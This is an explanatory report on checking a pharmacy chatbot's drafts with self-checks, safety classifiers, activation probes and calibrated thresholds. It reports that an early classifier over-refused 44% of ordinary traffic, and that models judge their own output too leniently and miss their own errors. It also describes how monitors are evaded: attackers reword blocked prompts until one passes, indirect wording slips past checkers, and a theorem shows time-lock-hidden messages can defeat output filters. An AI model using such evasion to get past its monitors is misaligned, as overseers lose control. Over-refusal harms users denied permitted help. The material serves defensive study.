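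The researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the harmfulness of code, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias either.

The effect was strongest when a model judged something it had written. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn arrangements. A developer who tested a checker only on examples the model hadn't written could therefore miss the problem and set the wrong threshold.

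All ten models showed the bias in at least one test, but none of the tests involved long, realistic tasks with many turns. The results were less consistent when the models judged fixed texts they hadn't written. On one set of essays, seven of the ten models judged the text more harshly when the conversation presented it as their own.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to choose its own text over others' text. It is hard to measure because a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical questions, handles this by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. If outside judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the difference is two places. The quality of the answer doesn't affect the comparison, because every judge ranks the same text.

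Studies that control for quality tend to find less self-preference than earlier ones. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own output over other models' output. It also cites a study in which only about half of previously reported cases of self-preference held up under a stricter test. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) gave 20 models pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the alternative and three were close to neutral. DeepSeek-V3.2 was among those that favoured their own answers most, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the strongest bias against its own.

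*CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark on child safety, found that judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family. The analysis covered 7,489 verdicts and allowed for the strictness of each judge and the quality of each model's responses.

Models seem to favour their own answers partly because they recognise them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference on coding tasks was stronger when the judge identified an output as its own. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that changing features such as word choice reduced harmful self-preference, but judges could still recognise their own answers by the opinions in them.

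Self-preference matters less than self-attribution bias when one model writes all the drafts, because a preference for its own text doesn't favour any one draft over the others. A judge may still favour the draft with the most predictable wording. Self-preference would matter more if the pharmacy collected drafts from two models and let one of them choose the winner.

### The self-correction blind spot

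*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models correct an error without being told to look for one. Tsui planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then let the model continue. For example, a model will usually correct a user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3, but if the same sentence appears in its own reply, it may end the reply there without correcting it.

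The blind spot is the share of a model's ability to correct errors that disappears when the error is in its own reply:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time after a user's error and 28 per cent of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65 per cent. The average blind spot across 14 open models not specially trained in reasoning was 64.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent.

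These figures come from planted errors, so they don't show how often a deployed model misses errors it could have corrected. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models then caught 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge to find them.

Reasoning models had a small blind spot, which was sometimes negative, meaning they did better with errors in their own replies than with errors elsewhere. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Ordinary training examples rarely show a writer making a mistake and correcting it, while examples produced by reasoning models often contain words such as "wait" and "however". Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the ordinary models' blind spot by an average of 89.3 per cent, without any training.

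A model with a small blind spot may still judge its own drafts unfairly. Reasoning training seems to help models correct errors as they write, but extra reasoning did not consistently reduce self-attribution bias when Claude Sonnet 4 rated finished code. The pharmacy would therefore have to test a reasoning model's verdicts as carefully as any other model's.

### Using a fresh context and the model's own drafts

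The simplest remedy for self-attribution bias is to judge the draft in a fresh context. The system opens a new conversation and puts the customer's messages, the leaflet, the draft and the objective into a single user message. The checker still has all the information it needs, but the system can reuse little of the KV cache. Khullar and colleagues warn that asking a follow-up question in the original conversation, which takes less computation, probably makes the check less accurate.

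Reviewing a draft in a fresh context doesn't always make a measurable difference. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, then had a model look for them. Review in a new session had an F1 score of 28.6 per cent, compared with 27.1 per cent for a single review in the original session, a difference that was not statistically significant. A second review in the original session scored 21.7 per cent, significantly worse than review in a new session.

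*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) points out that the comparison with a single review changed two things at once, because the reviewer worked in a new session and couldn't see the original request. Using planted errors may also have understated the benefit of a new session, since self-attribution bias is strongest when models judge their own work. The pharmacy should include the customer's question in the new session, but it can't expect a new session to fix errors that come from missing knowledge, which require outside evidence or an independent checker.

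Telling the model to act as a critic within the same reply is not a dependable substitute. In *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*, Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues (2025) had six models draft an answer as a helpful assistant and then assess it as a critical evaluator. The sceptical approach raised accuracy on truthfulness by 6.12 per cent but lowered it on bias detection by 6.10 per cent. The evaluator sometimes rejected conclusions that the context supported and replaced them with neutral answers. A model checking its own drafts for a pharmacy could similarly remove a clear warning because it sounded too definite.

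The pharmacy should test its checker on drafts from its own generator, presented exactly as they will be in the live system. Pharmacists could label the drafts without seeing the checker's verdicts. The pharmacy could then check the same drafts both in a fresh context and with a follow-up question, and keep the cheaper method if it performs as well.

A sample for testing the checker would need to include plenty of difficult requests, because a random sample may contain too few violations to measure recall precisely. If only 5 per cent of drafts break an objective, a random sample of 400 contains about 20 violations. A checker that caught 18 of them could have a true recall of about 70 to 97 per cent.

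### Anthropic's self-assessment

Anthropic uses the follow-up format that the self-attribution results give reason to avoid, and it works well for detecting misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction that the system adds after each of Claude's replies. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review the conversation and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

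On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. The false-positive rate was 1 per cent.

These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which can also make mistakes. They don't count misuse that both systems miss as an error, and they count a real case that only self-assessment finds as a false positive. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so some of its apparent false positives may have been correct.

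If the stronger classifier would flag 100 of 100,000 conversations, self-assessment flags 78 of those and about 1,000 others. Reviewers therefore need the priority score to decide which to read first.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), reports further results from Anthropic. Self-assessment added less than 2 per cent to the computation needed to run the model, while some separate safety models use nearly a quarter of a system's computation. Recall at a 1 per cent false-positive rate rose from about 16 per cent in the smallest of four models to 96 per cent in the largest. The method also worked on kinds of misuse that Anthropic deliberately left out of the training examples, with recall of more than 80 per cent for fraud.

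This improvement with size seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that better models don't gain more from checking their own answers. The results may differ because self-assessment mainly involves spotting harmful requests, which come from the user, so the model doesn't have to find a mistake in its own reasoning. Anthropic also trained Claude specifically for the task, whereas the models in the other studies only received a prompt.

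Self-assessment runs after the reply, so it serves as monitoring and doesn't block anything. Anthropic also tested it as a live block, but according to 凤凰网 this only lowered attackers' success rate from 79 to 54 per cent. Attackers can see which message triggered a block and keep rewording it until a version gets through. Anthropic therefore keeps the verdicts hidden, groups them by organisation each night and passes accounts with repeated high-priority flags to its safety team. In one investigation, this uncovered a single customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse.

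The pharmacy's problem is different because its customers are mostly honest, and the main danger is a wrong or overly personal answer from its own model. The check would have to judge the model's own draft before it is sent, and self-attribution bias and shared errors matter most when a model judges its own work. The 78 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how many bad drafts a self-check would catch.

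Training might make models more candid about their own work. Self-assessment builds on OpenAI's research on confessions (December 2025), in which models are trained to admit their failings in a separate statement after the main answer. Khullar and colleagues list confessions among the methods that imply the model wrote what it is judging, so a developer would still need to test for self-attribution bias.

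When a model reports a fault in its own draft, the report is worth acting on, even if the model misses other faults. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten AI agents that work through a computer's command line. The agents checked their work in 99.53 per cent of cases, and when a check reported an error, it was right 92.65 per cent of the time on average. Many wrong results still passed, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they found. The pharmacy could reasonably reject a draft when the model that wrote it reports a fault, but a clean report isn't enough reason to send one.

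## Using a separate model as the checker

A separate checker can catch mistakes that a generator tends to approve in its own drafts. Lu and colleagues found that this works especially well when the two models come from different families. However, the pharmacy would have to run a second model.

### Training a checker from written rules

The most detailed published account of such a checker is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). It describes two classifiers that guard Claude, one that checks the user's message and one that checks the answer. They block information that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

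Real examples of such answers are rare, so the researchers generated examples from a list of written rules, which they call a constitution:

1. They listed permitted and restricted kinds of content. The permitted list includes naming common medications and explaining school chemistry. The restricted list includes obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A model without training in refusing wrote requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
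3. A second model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
4. The researchers multiplied the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, and added a large pool of ordinary harmless text.
5. They trained language models on the results to tell harmful text from harmless text.

Sharma and colleagues describe the permitted list as essential for limiting over-refusal. A classifier whose only chemistry examples were harmful might learn to flag all chemistry. The pharmacy could likewise generate examples of what its dosing rule permits and forbids, but it would have to generate new ones and retrain the classifier whenever the rule changed.

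### Checking an answer as it streams

Most chatbots stream their answers, displaying each word as the model writes it, so a checker that needs the whole draft would make the user wait. Anthropic's output classifier instead estimates, after every token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. A KV cache keeps the extra computation for each new token small.

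If a checker stops an answer while it is being streamed, the user has already seen the beginning, so the system can't discard it and generate another without the user noticing. A pharmacy customer might read all seven words of "Two tablets a day will be fine" before the system stopped. The pharmacy's answers are short enough to hold back until they are complete. If its generator writes 100 tokens a second, a 200-token draft takes two seconds, and a checker could then judge the whole draft.

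Training a streaming classifier is awkward because each label describes a complete answer, while the classifier has to score unfinished ones. Suppose two answers in the training set start with the same sentence, and only one becomes harmful later. Ordinary training pushes the score for that shared sentence towards 50 per cent, even though the sentence itself is harmless.

The 2026 successor reduces this problem by giving each position in an answer a different weight in training. In Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the weight at position t is

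weight = e^(z_t/τ) ÷ (sum of e^(z/τ) over all positions)

Here z is the classifier's logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful, and τ is a setting that the researchers fixed at 1. If an answer has three positions with logits of −2, −2 and 3, the third position gets about 99 per cent of the weight. The classifier can therefore score a harmless opening as harmless without a penalty, even if the answer later turns harmful. In a harmless answer, a single confident false alarm gets almost all the weight and therefore a heavy penalty. This suits a streaming filter, because one alarm is enough to stop the answer.

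The researchers also averaged the logits over 16 tokens. If 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8, the average is −3.25, or a probability of about 4 per cent. Without averaging, that one token would score almost 100 per cent and stop the answer.

### The first system's refusals and computing cost

Anthropic's first version of the classifiers was too strict to use because it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. For the second version, Sharma and colleagues lengthened the permitted list, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also limited the rules to chemical weapons.

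The second version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. It added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. In automated tests with requests worded to get around the safeguards, the model refused more than 95 per cent of the requests with the classifiers and 14 per cent without them.

The researchers also tried prompting the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier, with and without worked examples. Every prompted version blocked fewer of the harmful attempts, refused more ordinary requests and took more computation than the trained classifiers. Prompted models have improved since early 2025, but a small specialised model is still cheaper to run.

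An average over all traffic can obscure differences in refusal rates between topics. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. When the researchers applied the improved method to the broader set of weapons rules, the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74 per cent. A pharmacy's questions are almost all about medicines, so it should expect more false positives than a general chatbot with similar rules.

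### How the successor cut the cost

Cunningham and colleagues changed the design in three steps. First, they replaced the separate checks on the request and the answer with an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the conversation before it. The conversation matters because some answers look harmless until the reader knows the question. The exchange classifier took 50 per cent more computation than the earlier design because a larger model now had to read the answers.

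They then split the work between two classifiers in a cascade. A small classifier reads everything and passes anything suspicious to a larger one. Since the small one doesn't refuse anything itself, it can raise many false alarms without blocking good answers. It was about a third the size of the larger one and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. If reading everything with the large classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 for the first stage and 0.10 for the second.

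The first stage now used about three-quarters of the computation, so the researchers replaced it with an activation probe. Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes each token. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to produce a score. The generator has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example based on Google's Gemma models, a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion.

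The final system worked in this order:

1. The probe scored every exchange as the generator wrote the answer.
2. If the score passed a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scored the exchange. This happened for about 5.5 per cent of traffic.
3. The system combined the two logits, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and compared the total with a second threshold.

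If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −4, the combined logit is −0.7, or a probability of about 33 per cent. The larger classifier can therefore correct a false alarm from the probe.

| System | Computation for checking, with the earlier design at 100 | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
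| Two-classifier cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline saving of 40 times compares the last system with the exchange classifier. Compared with the earlier design, the saving is about 29 times, partly because of newer models and more efficient software. The paper also compares the 0.05 per cent refusal rate with the 0.38 per cent from 2025, but the paper's own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073 per cent, which makes the reduction about a third. The cascade without a probe refused slightly less.

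The 0.05 per cent figure comes from a month in which the system scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. It includes any harmful exchanges the system rightly flagged, so the share of good answers wrongly flagged was lower.

### Comparing the three kinds of checker

A text classifier, a model that reasons over a written policy, and an activation probe differ most in the input they need. The first two need only the text the developer supplies, so they can check a draft from any generator. A probe needs the generator's activations, so a pharmacy that rents its model from another company and receives only text can't use one.

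| | Text classifier | Model reasoning over a policy | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The draft, and the conversation if supplied | The draft, the policy and any other text supplied | The generator's activations as it reads and writes |
| Extra computation | A pass through another model, often a small one | A pass through a larger model, plus the reasoning it writes | Almost none |
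| How to change the objective | Retrain on new examples | Edit the policy | Retrain on new examples |
| If the generator changes | The same classifier still runs | The same model still runs | Someone has to train a new probe |

A policy-reasoning model suits objectives that change often or have few examples. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* also recommends it where accurate, explained verdicts matter more than speed. The pharmacy could start with such a model, have pharmacists correct its verdicts and later train a cheaper classifier on the corrected verdicts.

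A probe draws on everything in the generator's context, including the leaflet, but it probably can't detect an error that the generator doesn't represent as one. If the generator has misread the leaflet's maximum dose, its activations may look the same as when the dose is right. A separate model that compares the draft with the leaflet is more likely to catch the error.

### Current practice at OpenAI and Anthropic

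Both companies run separate classifiers on live traffic. OpenAI (2025) reports that its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time, and that it combines automated systems with human review. For biology it uses two tiers. The first is "a fast, topical classifier model" (OpenAI, quoted in Cunningham and colleagues) that determines whether the content concerns biology, and only content that does goes to a more compute-intensive check. OpenAI also developed the approach behind gpt-oss-safeguard for internal use before publishing it.

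Anthropic's first stage screens for signs of misuse rather than for a topic. Anthropic's May 2025 account of its safeguards lists real-time classifiers, monitoring after the fact, access controls and rewards for people who report weaknesses.

Anthropic now needs classifiers to release some models at all. In April 2026, it decided not to offer its Mythos model to the general public because of its hacking ability. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, without its safeguards, Claude Fable 5 has the same ability. Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block every request for certain kinds of help, such as making ransomware. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company set its safeguards conservatively at launch in June 2026, and some legitimate work went to a less capable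 model.

### Catching what the generator would have refused anyway

A separate checker can have high recall and still add little. Suppose a pharmacy's assistant receives 100 requests that it should decline. It refuses 90 without the checker's help and answers the other ten. If the checker flags 85 of the 90 but only one of the ten, its recall is 86 per cent, but it prevents only one bad answer.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found this pattern in seven checkers. The study used 647 harmful requests, each written in three versions with the same intent: one only implied the aim, one stated it plainly and one stated it bluntly. The generator, Gemma-4-31B, attempted each version eight times. It answered at least once for 340 of the versions that only implied the aim, but for only 12 of the blunt ones.

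Each checker read either the request or the generator's activations as the generator processed the request. Karne set each checker to flag 1 per cent of 10,000 ordinary chat messages, then measured recall separately on the requests the generator refused and those it answered. The table gives the results for the indirect versions.

| Checker | Type | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Ratio |
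|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text classifier | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | Text classifier | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | Text classifier | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Policy-reasoning model | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |
| Linear probe | Activations | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | Activations | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | Activations | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |

The policy-reasoning model came closest to treating both groups alike, but on the plainly worded versions it caught 78 per cent of refused requests and 39 per cent of answered ones. The generator refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them when they were softer, and two graders both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of them. This weakens the reasonable objection that an indirect request is milder and deserves an answer.

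Karne's explanation is that the generator and the checkers both treat blunt wording as evidence of harm. To test this in Qwen3Guard, Karne measured how the classifier's activations shift from the indirect to the blunt version of a request, then added that shift to its activations while it read indirect requests, leaving their text unchanged. The share of requests flagged rose from 26 to 100 per cent, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. A shift measured only on harmless requests raised the share to 96 per cent, so the classifier was responding largely to bluntness itself. Karne ran this experiment on only one classifier.

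### Stacking checkers

Adding a second checker helps only if it catches violations the first one misses. Suppose two checkers each have a recall of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and the system rejects a draft if either flags it. The share of violations missed falls from 20 to 4 per cent if the checkers' errors are independent, but stays at 20 per cent if both miss the same violations. In either case, the false-positive rate can rise to almost 2 per cent.

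Karne's checkers were much closer to the second case. Fifteen of the 21 possible pairs missed requests together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Of the 344 requests that the generator answered only when they were softer, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153. The best pair missed 108, but flagged 1.8 per cent of ordinary messages. With its threshold loosened until it flagged the same share of ordinary messages, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116.

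With the total false-positive rate held to 1 per cent, no pair of checkers using the either-flags rule did better than the best single checker. Averaging two checkers' scores beat the best single checker for only one pair. Stacking all seven checkers was worse, with 184 misses, because each had to use a stricter threshold to keep total false positives down.

### Retraining on different wordings

Training worked better than stacking. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the rest, again with a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary messages. The choice of harmless examples made a large difference:

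| Training examples | Recall on answered requests | Indirect harmless messages flagged | Harmless messages with alarming words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless messages | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Both harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing scores on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

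When only the harmful examples included indirect wording, the classifier learned to treat indirectness as a warning sign. Adding harmless examples in the same wordings mostly fixed this. Messages such as "how do I kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program, remained a weakness. Even the best version flagged them 12 times as often as the original classifier did.

A common way to reduce false positives is to add safe requests that resemble harmful ones to the training set. When the training set did not also include the reworded requests, this addition cut recall on answered requests to 4 per cent. Most of the added examples were indirect, so the classifier learned to treat indirect requests as safe.

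The same lesson applies to the pharmacy's drafts. A generator told not to give dosing advice may rarely write "take two tablets" but sometimes write "many people your size find that two tablets work". A checker trained only on direct advice would miss the indirect kind, so its training examples should include direct and indirect versions of both forbidden advice and permitted information from the leaflet.

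### Activation monitors and the generator's own refusals

Developers hope that a probe will detect harm that the generator has recognised but not acted on. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested this in 15 models by treating each model's refusal as a detector. On a set of reworded requests, the typical model refused 32 per cent of the harmful ones and 4.5 per cent of the harmless ones. The researchers then set every monitor to flag as many harmless requests as the model had refused, and compared how many harmful requests the monitor flagged with how many the model refused.

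| Detector | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, reading activations at the end of the request | 23% |
| Latent Guard, reading activations just before the reply | 44% |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate text classifier | 40% |

These medians make the monitor look better than it was in a typical model. For the reading just before the reply, the median gain over refusal within each model was only 7.4 percentage points.

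Even that gain may not reflect an independent judgement of harm. Mishra and colleagues compared pairs of models, A and B, on the requests that one refused and the other answered. They measured how well a monitor on A predicted A's refusals, using AUROC, and did the same for B. Their statistic is

Π = AUROC for A + AUROC for B − 1

If both monitors measured only how harmful the request was, they would rank the requests the same way. Model B refused exactly the requests that model A answered, so a ranking that predicted A's refusals well would predict B's equally badly, and Π would be zero. Π was 0.04 when the monitors were read at the end of the request and 0.23 when they were read just before the reply. The second figure is about half the Π obtained by using each model's own estimated probability of refusing. The reading just before the reply, which caught more harm, was therefore tracking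 the model's decision to refuse.

Some of the extra catches were also refusals that the researchers' labels had missed. The researchers identified refusals by searching for set phrases. When they examined 135 harmful requests that the search had marked as answered, only 13 of the replies gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals that used different phrases.

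### Whether output checks have the same weakness

Karne tested checks on requests, as did Mishra and colleagues. Checking drafts instead avoids part of the problem, because a refusal contains nothing harmful to catch. If the pharmacy measures recall on violating drafts from its own generator, every catch is a bad answer that would otherwise have been sent. The recall figure becomes misleading again if someone else wrote the violations in the test set, since the generator might never produce them.

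A separate checker could still miss a bad draft if it and the generator's training both overlook the same indirect wording. The Anthropic papers offer some evidence on how much separate checks overlap. In the first system, with refusal training alone, Claude gave harmful answers to about 14 per cent of a sample of test requests. The input classifier reduced that to 2 per cent, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The output classifier therefore stopped three-quarters of what the input classifier let through, but this version of the system refused 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. The benefit could be smaller at a usable threshold.

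Cunningham and colleagues tested combinations of checkers at a threshold that flagged 0.1 per cent of ordinary conversations. They used about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to obtain harmful answers, and counted a failure only if the answer was harmful and the checker never flagged it, so requests the generator refused didn't count as failures. A probe combined with a small text classifier let through fewer harmful answers than either did alone, or than two text classifiers did together. The probe's scores also correlated less with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other.

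This is more encouraging than Karne's result for stacked checkers. Cunningham and colleagues trained their checkers for one narrow kind of harm and gave them the answer, while Karne used general-purpose checkers and gave them only the request. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the weight for each combination on the same data they used for testing, which favours combinations, though equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and classifier. They didn't report recall separately for plainly and indirectly worded harmful answers, so it's unclear whether the indirect ones were harder to catch.

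### The intractability theorem

In theory, no practical filter can reliably tell some harmful drafts from harmless ones. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for any language model there is a second model that takes about as long to run, and a definition of harm, for which no efficient filter can separate the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's harmless ones. The result holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model it checks.

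The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers working together. The best-known one asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Without the primes, the only known method is to square r, take the remainder, and repeat t times. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, the slow method takes ten squarings. The creator knows that 77 = 7 × 11, so they can replace the exponent 1,024 with its remainder after division by 6 × 10, which is 4. The answer is 2^4, or 16. With very large primes and a huge t, the creator still finishes quickly, while everyone else has to do all the squarings.

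Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide a message in ordinary text:

1. A harmless model picks each word with the help of random numbers.
2. The altered model replaces those numbers with a string containing a puzzle and a message encrypted with the puzzle's solution. The string looks random, so the text looks like the harmless model's.
3. A procedure can recover the string from the text, but reading the message requires solving the puzzle, which takes longer than any efficient filter can run.
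4. The definition of harm depends on the hidden message. An output is harmful if the message is.

The theorem shows that no general method can produce an efficient output filter for every possible model and definition of harm. It doesn't estimate how often a filter fails on an ordinary model, and the proof uses a model built to hide messages.

The definition of harm is just as unusual. A customer harmed by "two tablets a day will be fine" has read and understood the sentence, so a checker can read it too. A dose hidden in a puzzle that nobody can solve in a reasonable time wouldn't mislead anyone. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful.

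The paper's greater concern is outputs whose effects are hard to foresee, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. It also points out that attackers have exploited weaknesses that once looked artificial, as in the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network. These are good reasons not to rely on a filter alone for an untrusted and very capable model. But for objectives such as the pharmacy's, where the violation is visible in the text, the theorem does not establish the paper's broader conclusion that external filters cannot achieve safety.

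### Traffic that never reached the filter

A filter can also fail because some answers never pass through it. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on traffic from the contractors who rate and test its models. About 50,000 people generated roughly 133 million exchanges in that time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

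A software setting meant only for internal use caused the gap. It turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody reviewing flagged conversations would have noticed anything missing. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) discussed the company's real-time classifiers while the gap was still open. Anthropic now acknowledges that the report did not treat the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

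After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent through these platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but says the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown gaps of this kind exist.

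The classifiers' accuracy made no difference here. A filter with 90 per cent recall that checks only 95 per cent of traffic catches 85.5 per cent of violations if they are spread evenly, and far fewer if they are concentrated in the unchecked traffic. In tests of the first Constitutional Classifiers, a smaller fault of this kind, a software error, let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

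Measuring recall on a set of labelled drafts can't reveal either fault, because both are in the software around the checker. The pharmacy could find them by sending a known bad draft through every route that reaches a person, including the website, the phone app and the staff's test page, and confirming each time that the system blocks the draft and records the block.

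## Setting the threshold and handling rejected drafts

A checker that scores drafts needs a threshold to determine which ones to reject. If a high score means a likely violation, lowering the threshold catches more violations but also rejects more good answers. The right threshold depends on how rare violations are and what the system does with rejected drafts.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant writes a million drafts a year, and 0.1 per cent of them, or 1,000, break an objective. A checker with 80 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate catches 800 of these and misses 200. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,000 drafts, or 9,990, so only about 7 per cent of the drafts it flags break an objective.

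The pharmacy can change this by moving the threshold. The table uses invented figures for one checker at three settings.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Violations missed | Good drafts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% | 50 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Middle | 80% | 1% | 200 | 9,990 | 7% |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 400 | 999 | 38% |

To choose between the settings, the pharmacy must decide how bad a missed violation is compared with a lost good answer. The next table gives the total harm from each setting, measured in lost good answers.

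| One missed violation is as bad as losing | No filter | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 good answers | 10,000 | 50,450 | 11,990 | 4,999 |
| 100 good answers | 100,000 | 54,950 | 29,990 | 40,999 |
| 1,000 good answers | 1,000,000 | 99,950 | 209,990 | 400,999 |

Each row has a different best threshold. In the first row, the middle threshold is worse than no filter, even though it catches four out of five violations. An objective about tone might belong in that row and one about dangerous doses in the last, so each objective needs its own threshold.

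These totals assume that every wrongly flagged draft leaves the customer without an answer. If the pharmacy redraws flagged drafts, many of those customers still get one, so it can set a lower threshold. It therefore has to choose the threshold and how it handles flagged drafts together.

A threshold of 0.5 has no special meaning. Suppose developers trained the checker on equal numbers of good and bad drafts, and its scores are accurate for that mixture. A score of 0.99 then means odds of 99 to 1 that the draft is bad. If good drafts outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1 in live traffic, the same score means odds of 99 to 999, or a probability of about 9 per cent.

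If a missed violation is as bad as losing 100 good answers, the pharmacy should reject any draft with more than about a 1 per cent chance of containing a violation. For this checker, that chance corresponds to a score of about 0.91.

### Calibrating the threshold

A checker's scores are rarely accurate enough for that calculation. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) instead uses labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps false alarms below a chosen limit. The method works with any checker that gives a score.

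In their set-up, a separate model repeatedly scores an answer as the generator writes it. A high score means the text is probably safe, so the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold. A pharmacy that holds each draft until it is complete would need only one score per draft.

To calibrate the threshold, the builder takes n acceptable answers and counts how many of them each possible threshold would wrongly flag. If that number is k and the limit on the false-positive rate is ε, the builder chooses the highest threshold for which

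(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ ε

Adding 1 to the numerator counts the next answer as a false alarm, which allows for the limited sample size. With 999 acceptable answers and a limit of 1 per cent, the threshold may wrongly flag at most nine of them. With fewer than 99 acceptable answers, no useful threshold meets the limit, because the left-hand side exceeds 1 per cent even if k is zero. A limit of 0.1 per cent needs at least 999 acceptable answers.

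This method, conformal risk control, keeps the false-positive rate within the limit on average over all the samples the builder might have drawn. An unlucky sample can still produce a threshold with a false-positive rate above the limit. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version, which keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. At that level, a standard binomial calculation would allow only four false alarms among the 999 answers instead of nine, and the stricter threshold catches fewer violations.

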